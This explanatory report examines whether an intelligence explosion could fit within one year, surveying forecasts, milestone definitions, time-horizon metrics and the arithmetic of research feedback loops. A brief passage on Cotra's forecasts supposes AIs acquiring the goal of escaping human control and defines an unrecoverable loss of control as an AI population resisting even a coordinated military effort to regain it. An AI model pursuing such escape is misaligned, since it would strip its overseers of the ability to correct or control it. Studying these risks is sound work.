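# Whether an intelligence explosion could happen within one year, and how forecasts of extreme AI milestones should respond

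## What an intelligence explosion is and what "within a year" can mean

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of normal progress happen in months or less. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*). He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on how fast this happens, and it applies equally whether the second machine takes a week or a decade.

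Modern versions of Good's argument replace his single machine with a company. A firm such as Anthropic or OpenAI employs people who propose ideas, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and train the next model. If AI systems take over part of that work, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and it can take over a larger part of the work on its successor. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. In this report, "AI research" means all the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. The loop can start with less capable AI than in Good's version, because a company's models need only be good at AI research, not better than people at everything.

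*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the loop might run. In this scenario, AI does a growing share of research activities until it runs the whole process, and if no lasting bottleneck appears, capabilities then expand very quickly. Leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. To some observers this looks like the early stage of Good's loop, while others find it about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

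In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) decline to set a threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, and call any choice fairly arbitrary. They would still call it an explosion if replacing people with AI raised research to a much faster pace that then held steady, rather than continuing to accelerate. They distinguish a feedback loop in software from loops in chip design and chip manufacture. Training a new model takes about three months, whereas building a new chip factory takes years, so an explosion within one year would have to come mostly from software.

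### A date or a duration

"Within a year" can mean within a particular calendar year. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used it this way in January 2026, when she published predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, of what AI would be able to do by 31 December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did the same in November, when they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the explosion looked likely to happen in 2027. Their group, the AI Futures Project, builds quantitative forecasts of AI progress.

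"Within a year" can also refer to takeoff time, the time from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI. Someone can expect takeoff to last eight months without having any opinion on when it will begin. A takeoff from October 2027 to June 2028 would count as an explosion within a year by this measure, but would miss a deadline of 31 December 2027.

A forecast such as "superhuman in every field by 31 December" therefore comes true only if AI research is automated early enough in the year for the takeoff to fit into the time left. In Cotra's main route to that outcome in 2026, automation arrives around the middle of the year and a rapid explosion fills the rest. Automation in July would leave under six months, and a delay until October would leave less than three, which is roughly the time it takes to train one new model. This is why she put only 5% on AI that beats the top expert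 in every field by the end of 2026, against 10% on nearly full automation of AI research.

Probabilities for the duration are quite different. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate fully automated coding from superintelligence, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. (The model's own output with his settings was 26% and 43%.) These probabilities apply whether coding is fully automated in 2027 or in 2040. Because the period begins with the automation of coding, it includes the time AI needs to become good at the rest of research. Measuring from the full automation of research instead would make the takeoff shorter and raise the odds of it finishing within a year.

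Subtracting one forecast date from another is a poor way to recover a takeoff time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033. That looks like a takeoff of two or three years. Yet he added that once he saw research fully automated, he would expect the later milestone "probably within a year". Both can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three futures are equally likely:

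| | Research automated | Takeoff time | AI beats all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| Future B | 2031 | 3 years | 2034 |
| Future C | 2036 | 1 year | 2037 |

The median dates are 2031 and 2034, three years apart, while the median takeoff time is one year.

### The milestones

Forecasters mostly give numerical forecasts for milestones along the way, because a forecast of "an intelligence explosion" is hard to score. The table lists six of these milestones in the order people generally expect them.

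| Milestone | Test | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Programming |
| AI research parity | A leading AI company would lose more by giving up its AIs than by dismissing its human researchers and engineers | The rest of technical work, taken as a whole |
| Full automation of AI research | Dismissing all human technical staff would slow progress only slightly | Near-independence from human researchers |
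| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Research taste, meaning skill at choosing ideas and experiments, at the level of the best people |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | The AI outperforms the leading human expert in every field at comparable time and cost | Every field outside AI research |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and their machines could survive and multiply if all humans died | Power, chips, robots and repairs |

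*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the Automated Coder test. Parity is Cotra's term, which she explained in a later Planned Obsolescence post by comparison with farming. Removing tractors and other machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, while removing the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more useful. A company reaches parity when losing its AIs would hurt its research more than losing its human researchers would, though people may well still be better at many important parts of the job. Cotra thinks the rest could follow quickly. A company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, and she expects human researchers to be a net drag on progress within another year.

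The definition of full automation depends on what "slightly" means. Cotra set the threshold at a slowdown of less than 25%, which she called "pretty arbitrary", while Greenblatt allows about 5%. Cotra pictures people still setting broad goals that would take a human team years, while thousands of AI agents run the experiments.

The Superhuman AI Researcher's place in this order is less certain than the table suggests. Its test compares AI working alone with excellent people who have no AI, while the test for full automation measures what a company would lose if people stopped working alongside its AI. An AI could beat the best unaided humans and still do noticeably better with some of them around, so a company could in principle reach the Superhuman AI Researcher before full automation. The AI Futures Project also limits computing power. In its 2025 model, a Superhuman AI Researcher may use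 only 1% of the company's computing power for research judgment, and an Automated Coder only 5% for coding. An AI that needed most of the company's chips to do the work would not qualify.

Top-expert-dominating AI has at least two definitions. Cotra defines it as a system that can outdo the top human specialist in any field at large, long-term projects, with examples ranging from physics to statecraft and entrepreneurship. The AI Futures Project's working test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. A system could conceivably pass the jobs test and still be mediocre at statecraft. Both definitions fall short of "vastly superhuman". For superintelligence, the AI Futures Project requires a system that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median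 professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

Self-sufficient AI depends on physical infrastructure as well as ability. In the Planned Obsolescence essay that proposed the idea, Cotra lists some of what it would take: robots to keep the power running and maintain the buildings, then mines, wafers, chip factories and new power plants so that the population of AIs could grow. If people still built and maintained the power plants, AIs capable of that work might not have the robots in place when they needed them. In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years.

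These differences matter when the forecast dates are near. Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median timeline. The AI Futures Project, for example, has changed the milestone it forecasts. Its *AI 2027* scenario relied on a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. Its later forecasts use an "Automated Coder", which has a much weaker efficiency requirement. Readers who compare the two dates without noticing this change will misjudge how far the group's views have moved.

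### Time horizon

All six milestones are some way beyond what ordinary tests measure. The most widely used way to relate test results to the milestones is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI has a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced this measure.

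One of their tasks is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. An AI with a time horizon of 56 minutes would succeed at about half of the tasks of that length. The AI might take two minutes or two hours on each one, because the time horizon is based only on how long the tasks take a person.

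To estimate the figure, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed experienced professionals on most of them and had each AI attempt each task about eight times. Then they fitted a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By January 2026, according to Cotra, the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes.

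The number is easy to overinterpret. A 50% success rate is a low standard for a colleague, and the horizon at which AIs succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. The AIs also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, even when the tasks were the same length. The time horizon also varies greatly with the kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that on software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it had already reached between a month and several years by 1 March. That was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues, extending their own trend a year earlier, had not expected a one-month horizon on their tasks before mid-2028.

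No one knows how to convert a time horizon into a milestone, either. Lifland and colleagues admit it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

AI has beaten expectations on many well-defined tasks, but forecasters disagree about how much that should change their forecasts of extreme milestones. Cotra found in August that her smaller predictions were coming true 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, yet in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she doubted that she should "mechanically" raise her odds on the extreme ones. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Greenblatt changed his forecast more in response to related evidence, nearly doubling his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. AI's performance on huge, easily checked software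 jobs was among his main reasons, but he also wrote that not much of current AI research consists of such jobs. More data may not resolve the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side could fit the same new results into its existing view.

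## The arithmetic of a one-year deadline

In January 2026, Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme milestones, all with a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December.

| Milestone | Cotra's definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Losing all its technical staff would slow the leading AI company by less than 25% | 10% |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | A single system beats the leading expert in every field | 5% |
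| Self-sufficient AI | AIs and their machines could survive and multiply without humans | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | A population of AIs operates outside the control of any person or organisation, and could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy it or regain control | 0.5% |

She didn't think AI was close to any of these at the time. If a company had dismissed all its technical staff that January, she wrote, its technical progress would more or less have stopped. She thought that most likely nothing very dramatic would happen in 2026.

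The four probabilities mostly describe different stages of one scenario, in which mid-year automation leads to AI that beats every top expert by December. To become self-sufficient, AIs at about that level would then have to work out very quickly how to run industrial production, using the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that factories were making or other machinery already in place. Most of the 0.5% probability of loss of control came from the case where the same mid-year automation produced AIs with the goal of escaping human control.

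### Dividing one forecast by another

Since 5% is half of 10%, it is tempting to read the first two figures as a conditional probability: if full automation arrives in 2026, there is a 50% chance that AI beats every top expert before the year is out. Whether that is legitimate depends on how the two events are related. The definition of a conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and Cotra published P(B), which is the same as P(A and B) only if B never happens without A. For her first two milestones this is close to true. AI research is one of the fields in which a top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human, so a company that had such a system could presumably dismiss its researchers without slowing down much. The 50% is therefore a fair reading of her numbers.

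The other two divisions give only upper limits. Self-sufficient AI doesn't strictly require an AI that is better than every expert at everything. Greenblatt thinks that in a slow takeoff the robots and factories could be ready first. Some of Cotra's 2.5% may belong to futures like that, so dividing it by 5% gives an upper limit of 50% on the chance of self-sufficiency given top-expert-dominating AI. Similarly, dividing 0.5% by 10% gives an upper limit of 5% on the chance she assigned to losing control during 2026, given full automation during 2026.

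For that last figure, the deadline applies to both automation and loss of control. If automation had arrived in November 2026 and people had lost control of the AIs the following March, the forecast would have counted the automation but not the loss of control. So the 5% doesn't measure how dangerous Cotra thinks automation would be in the long run. The deadline also affects the 50%, which is an average over the dates in 2026 on which automation might have arrived. It would be much higher for a February start than for a November one.

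### Adding up the start dates

To separate the start date from the takeoff time, take each possible start date in turn. Multiply the chance that automation arrives on that date by the chance that takeoff then fits into the time left, and add up the results:

P(finish by *T*) = Σ P(start at *s*) × P(takeoff ≤ *T* − *s*, given a start at *s*)

Here *T* is the deadline and the sum runs over every start date *s* before it.

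For example, if a 10% chance of automation is spread evenly over the year, each month gets about 0.83%. If takeoff times follow an exponential distribution with a median of six months, half of all takeoffs finish within six months, three quarters within a year, and seven eighths within 18 months. Automation in mid-January leaves eleven and a half months, enough time for 74% of takeoffs to finish by the end of the year. Automation in mid-June leaves enough time for 53%, and automation in mid-December for only 6%. The average over the year is 46%, so the chance that a takeoff finishes by the deadline is 46% of 10%, or 4.6%.

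With these assumptions the sum has an exact solution. If *a* is the chance of automation during the year and *m* is the median takeoff in months,

P(finish) = *a* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*x*)) / *x*], where *x* = 12 ln 2 / *m*

The middle column below gives the results for four medians. In the right-hand column, the total chance of automation is still 10%, but the monthly chance rises steadily from zero in January, so December is the most likely month.

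| Median takeoff | Finished by the deadline, automation equally likely all year | Finished by the deadline, automation increasingly likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 6 months | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 12 months | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 21 months | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Even with a median takeoff time of three months, which is extremely fast, the one-year deadline reduces the original 10% by a third. With a median of 21 months, the longest in the table, the probability is still 1.7%, because an exponential distribution always includes some very quick takeoffs.

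The calculation also works backwards. Cotra's probabilities of 10% and 5% imply that half of the takeoffs that start in 2026 also finish in 2026. If start dates are spread evenly over the year, the median takeoff must then last a little over five months. The shape of the distribution hardly affects this result. If every takeoff lasted the same time, the median would be six months. If every takeoff took three months, roughly the time it takes to train one new model, plus an exponentially distributed delay, the median would again be a little over five months.

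The timing of automation within the year makes more difference. If automation becomes steadily more likely as the year goes on, takeoff typically starts later and has less time to finish, so the same pair of probabilities implies a median of only about three months. Rounding also matters. If Cotra had written 4% instead of 5%, the implied median with an even spread would have been more than seven months, and with 6% it would have been less than four. Two round numbers therefore can't narrow the median much further than roughly three to seven months.

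Any figure in that range is short. If the length of a takeoff is exponentially distributed with a five-month median, it has about an 80% chance of finishing within a year of its start, so someone who held Cotra's two probabilities would be fairly confident that an explosion beginning in 2026 would be over within twelve months. A 5% forecast with this deadline therefore depends on the reasons for expecting such speed, which come from the feedback loop and not from this arithmetic.

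### Medians and delays

Subtracting one of Greenblatt's median dates from another overstates how long he expects takeoff to take. Writing for Redwood Research, he put his median for AI research parity in early 2031 and his median for top-expert-dominating AI about three and a half years later. His median for the delay between the two was about 1.75 years, half the gap between those dates.

He attributes this to the long right tail of both waits. Automation could take a few years or several decades, and so could takeoff, but neither can take less than zero time. When one such wait follows another, the median of the total is usually larger than the sum of the two medians. Suppose that the wait for automation and the takeoff are independent and exponential, each with a median of three years. The median date for the end of takeoff is then about 7.3 years away, rather than six. Subtracting the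 three-year median for automation leaves 4.3 years, although the median takeoff is three.

Greenblatt's gap also arises partly because his 1.75 years applies only to futures in which parity arrives before 2035, while his median dates cover all futures, including those where AI progress stalls for decades. He thinks early parity and fast takeoffs tend to go together, so excluding futures with later parity shortens the delay. If parity arrived in mid-2028, he would expect an even shorter delay.

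On balance, an earlier takeoff seems likely to be a faster one. An early start would suggest that AI research is easier to automate than most people think, or that fewer new ideas are needed, and either would also make the later steps quicker. Greenblatt also expects growth in computing power to begin slowing within about three years, so computing power would be growing faster during an early takeoff. On the other hand, a company that automated its research in 2026 would have fewer chips in total than one that did so in 2032.

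A link between early automation and fast takeoff matters a great deal for a one-year deadline, because only takeoffs that start within the year can meet it. In an example with two equally likely kinds of world, the median takeoff lasts three months in one and three years in the other. If automation has a 10% chance of arriving this year in both, the chance that takeoff also finishes this year is 3.8%. If automation this year is instead 18% likely in the fast world and 2% likely in the slow one, the overall chance of automation and each world's takeoff time stay the same, but the chance of finishing rises to 6.1%, because nine in ten of the early starts now happen in the fast world.

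This is why the formula includes the words "given a start at *s*", and why putting Greenblatt's 21 months into the table would be unfair to him. It would give 1.7%, against Cotra's 5%, and make the two look further apart on takeoff than they may be. His figure covers starts at any time up to 2035, whereas hers cover only 2026, when both would expect an unusually fast takeoff if one happened at all. He also counts from parity, so some of the 21 months may pass before full automation. That part is probably small, since he gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation perhaps 26%, and Cotra thinks the two milestones "occur at similar times".

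### The shrinking window

A forecast with a fixed deadline loses probability as the deadline approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing new. The simplest case is a constant rate, in which every day without automation is followed by another day with the same small chance of it. If the chance is 10% on 1 January, the daily rate *r* satisfies

1 − e^(−365*r*) = 0.10

which makes *r* about 0.03%. In mid-August, with 140 days left, the chance that automation arrives before the end of the year is 1 − e^(−140*r*), or about 4%. Someone who still says 10% at that point must think that the rate has gone up by a factor of 365/140, or about 2.6. (Counting from 14 January, when Cotra made her forecast, the factor is 2.5.)

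Cotra repeated her 10% once, on 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). After she first published the figure, several other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. But after two months of surprisingly fast progress on software tasks, she wrote that 10% felt "in the right ballpark again". At a constant rate, the figure would have fallen to a little over 8% by then, so repeating it implied a rate about a fifth higher than in January. That difference is small enough to fall well within the vagueness of "ballpark".

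By August, the time left in the year had much more effect on the odds. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published on the 14th, Cotra was reluctant to raise her odds but wrote that the intelligence explosion "really could be this year". With twenty weeks left, a forecaster could avoid raising the odds either by keeping the probability at 10%, which would imply that automation had become far more imminent than it looked in January, or by keeping the January rate, which would cut the probability to 4%. People who compare forecasts from different months often mistake an unchanged probability for an unchanged opinion.

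A constant rate is probably too simple, because AI was improving all year and automation should have been more likely in December than in January. Cotra's longer-range forecast also implies a rising rate. Her median for parity, as Greenblatt reported it in the spring, was early 2030. If the chance of automation was 10% in 2026 and the cumulative chance has to reach 50% by early 2030, the chance must average about 17% a year after 2026. If the rate rises steadily from zero over 2026, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, more of the probability lies in the last months. A forecast of 10% in January then falls only to about 6% by mid-August, and repeating 10% implies a rate about 1.6 times as high as the January forecast did. The figure of 2.6 is best treated as the answer for someone who expected no acceleration within the year.

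The chance of a complete takeoff by the deadline shrinks faster than the chance of automation, because there are fewer days left on which automation could arrive and less time for takeoff after each of them. Cotra's numbers imply a median takeoff time of five months. With that median and a constant rate of automation, her 5% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of the year falls to about 1% by mid-August if automation hasn't happened yet. That is a fivefold drop, while the chance of automation falls by a factor of two and a half. When very little time is left, halving it cuts the chance of a complete takeoff to about a quarter of what it was.

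To keep the 5% in mid-August, a forecaster would need to believe either that automation had about a 20% chance of arriving in the next twenty weeks or that takeoff had become much shorter. Anyone who repeated both January figures, 10% and 5%, would be committed to an extreme belief, even though both numbers might look cautious. The median takeoff would have to be about two months, which is less time than a company needs to train one new model. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for a start date and a takeoff time separately.

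At the January rate, if automation hasn't arrived by 5 December, it has less than a 1% chance of arriving in 2026, and the chance of a complete takeoff by New Year's Eve is well under one in a thousand. Moving the deadline to the end of 2027 restores most of the lost probability, but the probability will shrink again if the new deadline approaches without automation. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Whether the rest of the explosion could also happen that year depends heavily on the month in which the AI researcher arrives.

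## How fast AI research could speed itself up

Cotra's January probabilities imply a takeoff of about five months, which is only possible if research keeps getting faster on roughly the same chips. Suppose a company's AI can do all of its AI research. The company runs many copies to look for better software, meaning everything except the chips: training methods, data, model designs, and the programs that let a model use tools. After each improvement, the same chips can run more copies, or faster and more capable ones, which then look for the next improvement.

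The AI research workforce could be very large from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such company's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reached expert level and took as much computing power to run as it does today.

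*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the possibility that the first AI to match experts needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. A company running them would have automated its research without speeding it up much, and faster progress would have to wait until running costs fell.

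Even after a huge initial jump in speed, progress will keep accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. The models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) show that progress may not keep accelerating even if AI research is fully automated, whereas Good assumed that it would.

### Software, chip design and chip production

In the chip design loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI takes over research at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories and do everything from mining raw materials to running the production lines.

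| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, much less to refine an existing one | About 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a new stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. The chip design loop could therefore complete about one cycle in a year, while the production loop would not complete any. The software loop could complete four cycles in that time even if every improvement needed a new training run, and more if refining existing models were enough. Software research will probably also be automated first, since it is entirely digital and AI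 companies have all the data on how their own staff do it.

Unfortunately for anyone hoping for a clear forecast, the only loop fast enough to fit within a year is also the one least likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, whereas twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas. (All three percentages leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.)

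### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running twice as many copies of the AI or through an equally useful gain in speed or ability. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, and 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people do.

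Forethought illustrates the idea with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half, so progress is slowing down. Suppose instead that the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Improvements still get harder to find, but each doubling is faster than the last (2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months) because the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty.

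The general rule follows from the definition of *r*. If *S* is the level of software and *E* is cumulative research effort, then

*S* ∝ *E*^*r*, and so *E* ∝ *S*^(1/*r*)

Each time *S* doubles, *E* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The extra effort needed for each doubling therefore also grows by 2^(1/*r*) from one doubling to the next. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime and gets through any given amount of work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

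2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The formula assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or the time needed for training, holds it back.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

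| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings completed in 6 months | Doublings completed in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | The same | 6 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 9 | Unlimited |
| 3 | 0.63 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With an *r* of 1.2, the first ten doublings take a little over six months and make software about a thousand times better. The eleventh takes less than ten days. By the formula, software would become infinitely good after about nine months, but some limit would stop the improvement before then, so even the "unlimited" result depends on where that limit is.

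Small differences in *r* have a large effect on the date. With an *r* of 1.3, the formula reaches infinity in under seven months, and with 1.1 it takes more than 16 months. Whether an explosion fits within a year can therefore depend on a difference in *r* much too small to measure. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that a deterministic equation of this kind can't show how uncertain its date is.

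Even an *r* of 0.7, where progress keeps slowing down, gives a 32-fold improvement in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of recent progress by the best AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. There would be no runaway, but AI that could already do all AI research would still improve for a year about as fast as AI does now.

### Estimating *r* from the past

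No company has fully automated its research, so estimates of *r* come from human researchers. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of Forethought's figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which published the underlying study with a summary called *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
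|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought calculated the last figure itself. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution. It gives more weight to image recognition, for which the data are better, but even there the estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4.

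These figures mostly cover ways of reaching the same performance with less computing power. Forethought raised them to a best guess of 1 to 4 to account for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and an explosion in software alone would not have that growth. The final range therefore includes both progress that slows down and a very fast explosion.

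The data have other problems too. The image recognition figure measures the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Research effort is also hard to define. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models rely on a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers would miss. Counts of staff at AI companies leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would probably raise *r*.

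A more basic worry is that the equation behind *r* was designed for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, the research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough sudden increase in researchers would produce almost any amount of progress immediately. But even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. I think this makes the estimates of *r* more useful for judging whether progress would speed up at first than for predicting what happens after twenty doublings.

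### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the period after full automation. Their simulation starts when a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips then stays fixed. Each run draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

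| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel work, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median initial speed-up is only 8-fold, despite the 900-fold increase in labour, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. The evidence for this number is thin. Interviews with five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the interviewer worded the question, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

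They reached their median *r* of 1.2 by making a series of large adjustments to the 1.4 measured for image recognition. They doubled this to allow for new abilities, then raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. Different but equally reasonable adjustments could easily have put the median below 1 or above 2.

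The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI to automate research takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible, given that people live short lives, learn from mediocre material and spend much of their time on other things. Combining these two gaps, they estimate that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling, so a typical explosion speeds up and then slows down.

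The fourth input makes the acceleration more gradual than in the simple formula. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, which is 97% as long with the median values, compared with 89% in the earlier table.

The results were as follows:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
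| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

The feedback loop has little effect on these overall probabilities. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. If the initial speed-up were 6 and the pace then stayed constant, software would double every two weeks and reach 24 doublings in a year. Under their assumptions, the chance of an initial speed-up of at least 6 is 60%. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year at a constant pace would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. The simulation's figures, which include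 the loop, are almost the same, at 57% and 18%, because the loop makes some runs much faster and others much slower, and these effects roughly cancel out.

In any single run, *r* matters most. With the other inputs at their medians, increasing *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 raises first-year progress from about one year's worth to nearly everything the ceiling allows. Increasing the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 raises it from about one year's worth to several years' worth. The distance to the ceiling matters less in a typical run, but it limits how extreme the fastest runs can be. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulated range, which would justify more probability on very dramatic explosions.

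Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. Requiring the company to retrain its models from scratch changed the one-year probabilities by no more than two percentage points. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, but that version also used a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling.

Three years of progress in one may not be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI. By Davidson and Houlden's very rough estimate, the *AI 2027* scenario fits about ten years of progress into the 13 months before AI becomes superintelligent in every field. Their simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. Lifland gives a takeoff of under a year a higher chance, 30%, even though he starts counting earlier, from automated coding.

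### Revisions from 2026

In February 2026, Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that earlier estimates of *r* contain two large errors in opposite directions. Many assume that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho's best guess is now a factor of ten, with an 80% range from two to fifty. Using ten instead of three would roughly double *r*.

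The other source of error is that some apparent software progress comes from larger training runs. Ho cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that kept enlarging its training runs would therefore see efficiency rise even if its researchers discovered nothing new. With a fixed number of chips, much of that gain would disappear. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he still gave about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

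Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more willing to accept the estimates as they stand. They use Ho and Whitfill's central values for *r*, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill also found that a simple correction for limited computing power cuts their estimates to a third, which puts all of them below 1.

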